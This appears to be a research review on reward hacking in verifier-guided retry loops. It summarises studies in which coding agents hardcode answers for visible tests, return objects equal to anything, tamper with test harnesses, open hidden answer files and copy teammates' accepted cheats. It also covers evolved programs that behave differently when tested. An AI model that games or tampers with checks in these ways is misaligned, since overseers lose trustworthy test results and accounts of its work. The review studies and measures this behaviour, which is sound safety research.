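This is gaming in the broad sense used here, but the descriptions give no sign that any model wrote a program in order to exploit the tests. For instance, no program in the list recognised the test inputs and returned memorised answers. The generator also could not learn from a rejection, since every sample started afresh.

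This is not conclusive, because ten programs are a small sample. Even if none of them was a deliberate exploit, up to about a quarter of all the wrong acceptances could still be deliberate exploits. The benchmarks are also public and old enough that the original tests could have been in the models' training data. A model that had memorized the tests might write code to fit them without any feedback, a possibility Stroebl and colleagues note they did not investigate.

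The wrong programs were also worse in ways that no test measured. Programs that passed only the original tests were less likely than correct ones to follow prompt instructions to use a particular variable naming style, comment each line or keep functions short. This was true for every model and every measure. A user who accepts such a program therefore tends to get code that is also harder to read, which makes the mistake harder to find later.

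### Two false-positive rates that move in opposite directions

Iyengar used the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released and found what looks like the opposite result, that fixed tests accept more of a stronger model's mistakes. The three models he tested on CodeContests fit the same pattern.

Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a model's accuracy is strongly correlated with its "false positive rate". But Iyengar uses that term for the false-accept rate, which rises with a model's ability, while Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as ability rises.

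A stronger model's wrong programs can be more likely to pass the tests even when fewer of its accepted programs are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and the tests accept 5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 30% of its wrong programs. If the tests accept every correct program, 17% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes an eighth as many wrong programs, which outweighs each one being six times as likely to pass.

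A plausible reason for the rising false-accept rate is that a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to involve rare inputs that a small test suite leaves out. A weak model often fails at the main part of a task, which even a few tests will catch. Ambiguous tasks could add to the effect. If a strong model's only "errors" on a task are defensible readings of an unclear description, the original tests will accept nearly all of them.

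A second apparent conflict is with the EvalPlus results for first attempts, where 14% of accepted programs were wrong for both GPT-4 and StarCoder. That comparison included only the tasks each model passed on its first attempt. StarCoder's first program failed the original tests on about two-thirds of the tasks, and GPT-4's on about an eighth. Unlimited retries add programs for these tasks, where a weak model's accepted programs are most likely to be wrong. Two models can therefore have the same error rate among accepted first attempts but very different rates once both are allowed to retry.

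### Varying the strength of the check

Holding the generator fixed and changing the check shows more directly how the check limits retries. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) did this as a baseline for its own training method. It used 28 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved each one in some attempts, but in fewer than 70%.

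The team compared seven checks. One accepted every program, and three others rejected about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs. The remaining three were the benchmark's public tests, its private tests, and the two sets combined. The combined set also determined which programs counted as correct. To build the three intermediate checks, the team sampled 512 programs per problem and recorded which wrong programs each test rejected. They then picked sets of tests whose combined rejection rates came closest to the targets. For extra tests generated by a model, they took the expected output from programs known to be correct and dropped any test on which those programs disagreed.

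More samples improved plain resampling mainly when the check was strong, as the formula for a single task predicts. The table shows the formula's predictions, not experimental results, for the probability that the loop delivers a correct program when the generator is right 10% of the time and the check accepts every correct program.

| Wrong programs the check rejects | 1 try | 8 tries | 64 tries |
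|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 75% | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| All | 10% | 57% | nearly 100% |

A check that rejects three-quarters of wrong programs triples the chance of success, but nearly all of that gain comes in the first eight of 64 tries. Yoshiyama and colleagues needed only one or two well-chosen tests per problem to reach this rejection rate, while the full suites averaged 40. The sample of 28 problems is small, and the intermediate checks were tuned to this model's mistakes, so the same tests might reject a different share of another model's programs.

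### Guided search

The experiments described so far checked only finished outputs. A check can also be used earlier, to discard partial solutions that look unpromising. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares this approach with plain repeated sampling. It uses beam search, which generates several candidates for the next step of a solution, keeps those that a learned verifier scores highest, and continues from them. The attempts are no longer independent, because the verifier's scores determine which ones continue.

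The team used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH. They tried an outcome verifier, which predicted whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and a step verifier, which predicted whether each step was correct. With one finished solution per problem, search guided by a verifier clearly outperformed plain sampling. On GSM8K, the step verifier raised the share of problems solved by more than 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions, plain sampling had overtaken guided search, and at 32 it led by about 5 points. On MATH, search with the outcome verifier fell behind at four solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

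These figures measure coverage, so the loss occurred before a final answer was chosen. Yu and colleagues traced the failures of the outcome-predicting search by completing each partial solution several times to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the unsolved problems, depending on the model and benchmark, there was a step at which workable partial solutions existed and the verifier kept none of them.

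If anything, the comparison favored guided search, because it matched the two methods by the number of finished solutions even though guided search generated eight candidates at every step for each one it kept. Guided search also fell furthest behind on the hardest problems, where guidance should matter most. With DeepSeekMath and the outcome-predicting verifier, guided search at 32 solutions trailed by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest level, the gap on that level grew to 33 points.

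Guided search with a poor check stops generating correct solutions, which is a different kind of harm from accepting a wrong output. A plain retry loop with a poor check still generates them, even if the check can't identify them, so a better check could recover them later.

### When code and tests share a mistake

Human programmers wrote the original HumanEval tests without knowing what any model would produce. In many newer systems, a language model writes both the code and the tests, often from the same description of the task. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when that description contains an error.

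The researchers inserted one false sentence into each task description, for example that an input list was already sorted. The hidden tests that defined correctness stayed the same. A model then wrote 64 programs per task, and a verifier model wrote tests from the same altered description. The system returned the program that passed the largest share of those tests. The researchers also ran a version with a true but irrelevant sentence, to check that any change came from the false statement and not just from the extra text.

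The study tested five models on HumanEval+, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, in 11 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the largest open model tested.

| Benchmark | Description | First program correct | Chosen program correct | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | original | 83.7% | 85.8% | 90.5% |
| HumanEval+ | false premise | 69.4% | 72.0% | 84.0% |
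| MBPP | original | 70.6% | 74.7% | 78.7% |
| MBPP | false premise | 58.5% | 68.7% | 78.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | original | 74.5% | 86.4% | 91.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | false premise | 66.6% | 80.3% | 88.4% |

On MBPP, the false premise did not reduce the share of tasks with a correct program among the 64, but the system chose a correct one less often. Across all 11 combinations, the accuracy of the chosen program fell by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The share of tasks where the system returned a wrong program despite having a correct one rose by 4.3 points. That share rose in every combination, but the increase was statistically significant on its own in only four. With or without the false premise, using the tests to choose a program was more accurate than taking the first one in all 11 combinations.

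Much of the failure came from the tests. With the original HumanEval+ descriptions, 41% of the list inputs in the 32-billion-parameter model's tests were unsorted. That share fell to 22% when the description claimed that lists were sorted, while the irrelevant sentence made almost no difference. As a result, fewer tests could expose programs that relied on sorted input. In one task, the chosen program stopped checking a list at the first even number, as if every later number were even too. Another of the 64 programs checked the whole list, but it scored lower on the tests.

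He and colleagues confirmed the cause by keeping the same 64 programs and removing the false sentence only from the verifier's prompt. The rate of avoidable wrong choices fell by 3 to 8 points, depending on which model wrote the tests.

It is arguably a little unfair to call a program wrong for relying on sorted lists, since it does what the altered description says. The experiment still reasonably imitates a specification that contains a mistake, and such mistakes are fairly common in practice. How often they take this form is unknown, and He and colleagues make no claim about it.

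Adding more tests helped little. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, going from 5 tests per task to 30 left the rate of avoidable wrong choices unchanged on HumanEval+ and lowered it by only 2.6 points on MBPP. The extra tests came from a model that had read the same false sentence, so most of them missed the same errors. Sampling more programs while keeping the same kind of tests did not help either. The accuracy of the chosen program on HumanEval+ went from 77.0% to 76.7%.

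## Experiments in which each attempt sees why the last one failed

Independent retries have constant precision as long as the base rate p and the false-accept rate f stay the same from one attempt at a task to the next. Feedback can raise both, because an error message that helps the generator correct its mistake can also help it write a wrong output that passes. So f can rise between attempts even if the check hasn't changed.

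### A rising false-accept rate

Suppose the earlier generator, which is right 10% of the time, is paired with a check that accepts 90% of correct outputs and, at first, 10% of wrong ones. Suppose also that feedback never helps with the task itself, so p stays at 10%, but each error message raises f, the share of wrong outputs accepted, by ten percentage points.

| Try | False-accept rate | Precision on this try | Passed so far | Correct and accepted so far | Wrong and accepted so far |
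|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | 62% | 22% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 79% | 25% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% | 90% | 27% | 63% |

With five independent tries, the loop would pass 63% of the time, and half of the accepted outputs would be correct. Feedback lifts the pass rate to 90% but lowers the chance of a correct output from 31% to 27%, because a wrong output now often ends the loop before a correct one appears.

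The example is deliberately pessimistic, since feedback usually raises p as well. By the earlier formula for the odds, if τ stays constant, precision rises whenever p/(1 − p) grows by a larger factor than f. If the first error message doubled both p and f, to 20% each, precision on the second try would be 53%, slightly higher than on the first. Whether p/(1 − p) or f grows faster has to be measured.

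### Essays revised for a model judge

In the early demonstrations, the model was not trained between rounds, so any change in its outputs came from the conversation. Researchers call reward hacking that arises this way in-context reward hacking. Alexander Pan and colleagues showed a form of it in 2024, when a language model that repeatedly revised tweets for engagement also made them more toxic, as measured with simulated people. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, by a separate team (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), notes that the toxicity was a side effect of pursuing the goal, and tests whether a score can diverge from the quality it was meant to measure.

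The experiment started with 23 personal essays for college applications. One copy of a model acted as judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggesting changes, and a second copy rewrote the essay. After five rounds, three human graders scored each version using the same rubric, and no grader saw more than one version of an essay. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The judge and the humans agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising by the end.

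As a control, a fresh copy of the judge scored single essays without seeing the conversation, and its scores were close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came mostly from the judge inside the loop, whose scoring shifted as the conversation went on. The gap between the in-loop judge's scores and the human ones was clear only when writer and judge had seen the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three shared rounds than with one. The check was neither fixed nor independent of the writer, and this can happen in any loop where the judge keeps its history.

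### Tests that no correct program can pass

The quality of an essay is always open to argument. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by altering test suites so that they contradict the task. One version changes the expected result of a single test, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The prompt tells the model to follow the written description and, in its strictest form, to stop and report any flawed test. A correct program must then fail, so every pass is a violation, and Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the cheating rate. They built 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions.

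They also compared giving the agent one submission with giving it several and telling it which tests had failed. On average across models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

That is a modest rise, and it is hard to explain because the agents got extra tries and feedback together. They also had a command line and access to the test files, so they could probably run the tests before their first submission, in which case the 33% already reflects some feedback. If each submission had independently had a 33% chance of cheating, ten submissions would have included at least one cheat 98% of the time. Most agents that resisted at first evidently kept resisting, which looks more like a stable tendency on a given task than an independent chance of cheating on each try.

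Access to the tests mattered far more. When Zhong and colleagues hid the test files, cheating fell almost to zero, although the agents also did worse on the ordinary tasks. This makes sense because an ordinary mistake is very unlikely to produce an arbitrary wrong answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found ordinary mistakes, but writing the programs that passed here required knowledge of the check. Some returned a stored answer for the tested input, and others returned an object that counted as equal to anything. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing the test file but did not prevent these other methods.

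The instructions made a large difference too. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a looser prompt and 1% with the strictest one. With the strictest prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Letting agents leave the loop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. So agents cheat partly because the loop gives them no acceptable alternative to passing.

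### Longer loops

Agents that build large programs go through many more rounds. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that exercised features one at a time, while hidden tests combined the same features. The paper calls the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. More rounds of revision did not close this gap, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps.

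Most of the gap is less deliberate than its name suggests. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. In a typical failure, a database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because features that worked alone did not work together. An agent can easily produce such a program by repeatedly fixing the last reported failure, without trying to game the tests.

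In one run that differed from the others, Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a "compiler" that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Access to the tests made this exploit possible, and the search program around the agent then kept it over the real compiler through ordinary selection, because its visible score was higher.

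Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, come closer to isolating the effect of the error message. They gave agents example programs from a model that had learned to tamper with a weak test harness, and used a stricter harness to expose tampering. With three examples, GPT-5.5 copied the tampering in 0.8% of first submissions. When a failed submission came back with its failure trace, the model tampered at some point in 14.5% of those cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1.8% and 12.8%.

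At 0.8% per try, it would take about 20 independent tries to reach 14.5%. But the two rates have different denominators. The second covers only tasks where the first submission failed, which are presumably harder, and it counts a run if any revision used the trick. The GPT-5.5 figure also varied a lot between repeats. Claude Opus 4.7's rate of copying the trick fell from 51.5% of first submissions to 26.6% of the feedback cases, probably because the runs most prone to copying had already passed and left the loop.

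A model that remembers earlier tasks can reuse an exploit it found in one of them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had three models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row. The models remembered earlier games, and the answer was in a hidden file on the same system. A model often played several games before it first opened the file, and after that it nearly always opened it again. Roth and colleagues call this addictive, but 20 runs per model are too few to justify that word. An agent that has found the file can reuse it without searching again, and some runs may have been prone to opening it from the start. Two other models never opened the file in this set-up.

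### The rival explanation: habits learned in training

Training could also explain all of these results. Developers train coding models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass automated checks, so a model could have learned to exploit checks before the experiments began. The retry loop would then reveal the gaming without causing it.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) argues that models learned to look for leaked answers in leaky training environments, though its experiment did not test this claim. Gui gave frontier models unseen programming problems in an environment built so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model searched for a leaked answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, and some used increasingly specialised methods. Since there was nothing to find, success during the run can't have encouraged the search, and a habit acquired earlier is the natural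 explanation. A reaction to failure could also explain the pattern, because hard problems are where honest attempts keep failing.

*ImpossibleBench* found the opposite pattern, with more cheating when the original task was easy. The two results probably don't conflict. Every task in *ImpossibleBench* is impossible, even if the original was easy, so the original's difficulty mainly affects how much code an agent must understand before it can cheat.

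*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI described by the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 (2026), gives more direct evidence of a trained tendency. The researchers trained copies of a model on made-up documents so that one copy would believe its grader rewarded finished tasks and another that its grader rewarded honesty. Each copy then promised not to edit a file that the task required it to edit. A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when trained to believe the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when trained to believe it rewarded honesty. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader was enough to change its behavior, even without a retry loop.

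If gaming is a habit, developers can presumably train it away, and in December 2026 some seemed to have done so. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are "far less likely to cheat", based on the Frontier Hazard Tracker from the AI safety company Gray Swan. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's reward-hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The gaming rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

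So the comparison is with other companies' models, not with the same companies' earlier ones. If each model had 125 runs, 0.8% is a single run, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported earlier that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. Those figures can't establish a trend either, because they come from cybersecurity tasks with their own rules.

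Low rates of gaming in a test may also not carry over to ordinary use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Anthropic's models took a tempting shortcut in one environment. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in 7% when a line in the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The loop was the same for both models, so it can't easily explain the gap between them on its own.

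### Contrasts that would separate selection from habit

An experiment could distinguish selection, feedback and habit as causes of gaming by running one model on the same tasks in four ways: a single attempt, many independent attempts, many attempts that each see only the word "failed", and many attempts that see the full error message. If gaming is a habit, it should appear in the first attempt. Under selection alone, the rate of gaming per attempt stays flat on each task, while more gamed outputs are accepted as attempts accumulate. If feedback matters, the rate rises with the attempt number, and comparing the "failed" and full-error conditions shows whether the agent is reacting to failure or to details of the check.

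Later attempts have to be compared with earlier ones on the same tasks, since a changing mix of tasks can produce a rise in gaming without any feedback. The comparison from Hu and colleagues has this weakness. Repeating the experiment with a version of the model from before reinforcement learning would directly test whether the gaming is a habit learned in that training.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) offers a convenient way to keep the books. For a system π, let Ĵ(π) be the score it gets and J(π) its true performance on the same scale. The gap is

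g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

and g(π) − g(π₀) is the part that optimisation has added since the starting system π₀. In the example with the rising false-accept rate, take the pass rate as the score and the share of correct acceptances as true performance. The gap is 9 points after one attempt. Five independent attempts would widen it by 22 points, and feedback by another 32. A study that reported only the final 63 points could not say which of these it had found.

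None of the experiments described so far includes all four conditions. *ImpossibleBench* varied the number of submissions and the feedback together, and Gui's design has no condition that removes failure.

### Agents that see an accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest, because its experiments held a model's weights fixed and varied what the model had seen. All 17 experiments were preregistered and used problems from *ImpossibleBench*, mostly with GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents were instructed not to treat test inputs specially, and to abort and explain if they could not do the task as specified. They could open a shared record of other agents' submissions, usually labeled by whether each had passed the tests.

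Of the agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The table gives some of the narrower contrasts, but its rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty team record | 4 of 68 |
| No record, but a sentence saying that code passing the tests is accepted | 30 of 68 |
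| Honest code from six teammates, all of which failed | 14% (0% with an empty record) |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had ruled on it, nearly always a rejection | 59 of 172 |
| An accepted cheat, shown as the agent's own earlier attempt | 72 of 84 |
| The same accepted cheat, shown as a teammate's | 84 of 84 |

Two rows matter most for feedback retries. Seeing honest code that had failed raised cheating from 0% to 14%, even though nothing in the code showed how to cheat, so evidence of failure can have an effect by itself. An agent that believed it had already cheated without being caught mostly repeated the cheat, and any agent that can see its own history is in the same situation.

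Vaid suggests that agents may treat the label as permission to cheat, or may copy the record because it gives them a method that works. Both seem to be involved. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label matters, but most agents still copied. The effect was also mainly limited to the conversation in which agents saw the cheat. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where one planted cheater had led to widespread copying on the first problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

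These tasks are an extreme case because no honest program could pass, so every accepted entry in the record was a cheat. Ordinary records also contain honest passes, which seems to help. When Hu and colleagues had an agent combine several candidate programs into one, the combined program almost never kept the exploit if an honest candidate had also passed.

Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, an older Claude model copied readily and GPT-5.5 seldom did. So exposure alone does not determine whether a model games the check. Neither does habit, because Luna's behaviour changed from one record to another while its weights stayed the same. Most likely, training determines how easily a model can be pushed into gaming the check, and the loop determines how often something pushes it.

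### When accepted outputs become training data

The two explanations merge if developers train a model on outputs that passed. Suppose that on some task 2% of attempts are correct, 1% pass through a gap in the check, and the rest fail. A third of the accepted outputs are gap passes. If the next version of the model imitated the accepted outputs perfectly, it would produce a gap pass on a third of its attempts instead of 1%. Precision would stay at two-thirds, as the theory of independent retries predicts, even though gap passes had gone from a rare accident to a regular behavior. If the model cannot solve a task at all, every accepted output it trains on for that task is a gap pass.

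Reinforcement learning can strengthen this effect. One common method generates a group of outputs for the same task and weights each by how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. A passing output gets a weight of 1 if half the group passes, but 3.9 if it is the only one of 16 to pass. *Kevin (2025)*, which trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, reports that when a small model could not write working code, outputs that just copied or called the reference version were probably the only ones to earn any reward, and training reinforced them disproportionately. Starting with a stronger model helped, but it still produced shortcuts, and the team had to tighten the check.

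Hu and colleagues deliberately produced the effect. They first trained four open models on documents that explained how the test software worked, then ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, mainly rewarding passes on the weak harness. In all four models, the pass rate on the weak harness diverged from the rate on the strict one, and known tampering tricks accounted for most of the difference. In a second version, the prompt described the tricks, and forbidding them delayed and reduced the gaming but did not prevent it. Zhao and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code*, in which an earlier stage of training with 1% cheating examples was enough to make a model prone to severe gaming during reinforcement learning.

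Selecting on a score does not always increase gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents (2026)* repeatedly rewrote the software around its agents and selected rewrites by a numeric score, which could easily have favoured those that inflated the score. The later agents gamed their checks less than the earlier ones on a family of tasks outside the selection benchmark. The paper could not identify which rewrites were responsible.

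## Case reports from automated search

Some automated search systems, which are older than language models, have no trained model. They make random changes to a population of candidates, score the results automatically and keep the best. If their outputs game the check, habits learned in training cannot be the cause, so variation and selection are enough to produce gaming.

### Evolved creatures

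In digital evolution, software copies candidate designs with random changes, scores each copy with a formula called a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of results that surprised them.

In 1994 Karl Sims was trying to evolve simulated creatures, built from connected blocks, that could walk. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies instead of limbs and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Falling converted their height into speed, and the fitness function measured only speed. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

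Fixing one flaw in a check can shift selection toward outputs that exploit another. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off and toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole into the air. They scored nearly ten times better without jumping.

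In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and almost immediately got solutions with nearly perfect scores. They applied so much force that the number became too large to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing. This is an example of the extremal variety of Goodhart's law, because the simulator gave wrong results only at forces that no engineer would have tried.

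Charles Ofria's case looks most like deception. He studied small self-copying programs and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system ran the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria then randomised the inputs, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A mutant that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

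Ofria's programs had no representation of him or of the purpose of his test. Mutants that copied themselves quickly during the test disappeared, while those that copied themselves quickly only outside the test left descendants. If a language model behaved like this, many observers would suspect that it was hiding its abilities.

These populations differ from Alice's search for a French speaker because the attempts are not independent. Each generation descends from the previous generation's high scorers, so a design that slightly exploits a gap in the check may have offspring that exploit it more. The share of candidates that exploit the gap can therefore rise even though no candidate receives an error message.

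### A patch that passes every test

Automated program repair closely resembles the loop of a coding agent. The user supplies a faulty program and a test suite, and the tool makes random changes to the program until all the tests pass. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, uses the failing tests to guess which lines are at fault. It deletes code there or copies in code from elsewhere in the program, then creates new variants from those that pass the most tests.

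Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg, when repairing a faulty sorting program, produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and the tests then gave it and all the others a perfect score. Deleting the files had changed the check itself and in effect raised its false-accept rate to 100%.

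*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) includes a more ordinary patch, short enough to follow step by step. A student in an introductory course had to write a function that returns the median, or middle value, of three numbers. The function checks whether the first number is the median, then the second, then the third, but the last check covers only cases where the first number is the smallest. If the third number is the median and the first is the largest, the function returns nothing, so it failed one of its six tests, which had the input 2, 0, 1.

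GenProg deleted the condition that returned the first number when it lay between a smaller second number and a larger third. It then inserted a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. For 2, 0, 1, the new rule correctly returns 1. In the other five tests, the second number is never smaller than the first, so neither change affects them. The patch passed all six tests, and GenProg accepted it.

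The table shows what happens when the second number is smaller than the first. Only the top row was in the test suite that guided the repair.

| Input | Median | Student's function | Patched function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | no answer | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Three different numbers can be ordered in six ways. The student's function was wrong for one of them, and the patched function is wrong for two.

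With a different random seed, GenProg produced a patch that returns the third number whenever neither of the others is the median. This patch is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues object that it still returns a number simply because it equals another one, but if two of three numbers are equal, that value is the median. Both patches passed all six tests, so which one a user would receive depended on the random seed.

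### How often repairs were right

Smith and colleagues ran GenProg and a simpler tool, TrpAutoRepair, on 778 faulty student programs. The instructor's tests served as the check, and a held-out set of automatically generated tests measured patch quality. The median accepted patch from each tool passed all the tests used in the repair but only 75% of the held-out ones. If a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Patches were better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests. They were much worse when the generated tests guided the repair and the instructor's tests were held out.

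TrpAutoRepair tries random single edits until one passes the tests, without building new candidates from high-scoring ones. This makes it very nearly an independent retry loop with a fixed check. Its patches overfitted the tests about as much as GenProg's, so selection can produce wrong outputs that pass the check even when the search has no inheritance, feedback or aims.

The students overfitted too, even though they knew what the exercise was for. They could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and after each submission they learned only how many tests had passed. Their final programs did not differ significantly from the tools' patches on the held-out tests.

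Results on larger programs were far worse. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real C software. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined these patches and those of two related tools, RSRepair (another name for TrpAutoRepair) and AE, which searches in a fixed order instead of at random.

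| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Gave correct output on every test input | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Of these, amounted to deleting functionality | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Most of the accepted patches gave wrong output even on the test inputs, and they passed because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only whether the program reported a normal exit, not the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version. The harness also didn't check the part of the exit code that signals a crash, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could pass.

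The 110 GenProg patches that did give correct output on every test input mostly passed because test coverage was thin. Typically, only the failing test used the defective feature, so deleting the feature made the failure disappear. One libtiff defect was an incorrect check for integer overflow. The accepted patches removed the check, which reopened a vulnerability that let remote attackers run code. Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for three of them, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

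They also corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The most likely reason is that the changes GenProg could make included almost no correct patches. Another system could reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could reach only three of those patches.

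The formula for precision predicts this outcome. When the base rate is close to zero, nearly every accepted output is wrong, even if the check rejects most wrong outputs. These studies therefore don't contradict the case for Alice, and they don't show that patches became less reliable as the search went on. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test to begin with, so the scores offered the search almost no guidance. Qi and colleagues note that GenProg's genetic search can become little more than random search in that situation.

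### Faster kernels and extremal mathematics

A language model is a much better source of variation than random edits because its changes usually make sense. It can also read the check, which makes the cause of any gaming harder to identify.

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, recounts how a Twitter user inspected some of the kernels and found that they had cheated the evaluation. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana then admitted that a memory flaw in its evaluation code had sometimes let the system skip the correctness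 check.

Such a flaw is especially harmful when the search selects for speed. A kernel that exploits it can skip some of the calculation and still pass the correctness check, so it may run faster than any kernel that does the full calculation. Even if only a few candidates exploit the flaw, a search that keeps the fastest will tend to keep those few. Independent checks were therefore most important for the largest reported speed-ups.

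In AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding system from Google DeepMind, a language model rewrites the better programs in a population, and a user-written evaluator scores the mathematical object each program constructs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It matched the best known construction on most problems and improved on it in several. They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

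Some loopholes arose because the evaluator tested a condition at finitely many points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must be positive on a whole interval but the evaluator checks only a thousand points, a function that is negative between two of them can pass. For a problem about the size of polynomials on a circle, Georgiev and colleagues used a mesh coarse enough to keep the search fast, then rechecked the finished constructions on a finer one.

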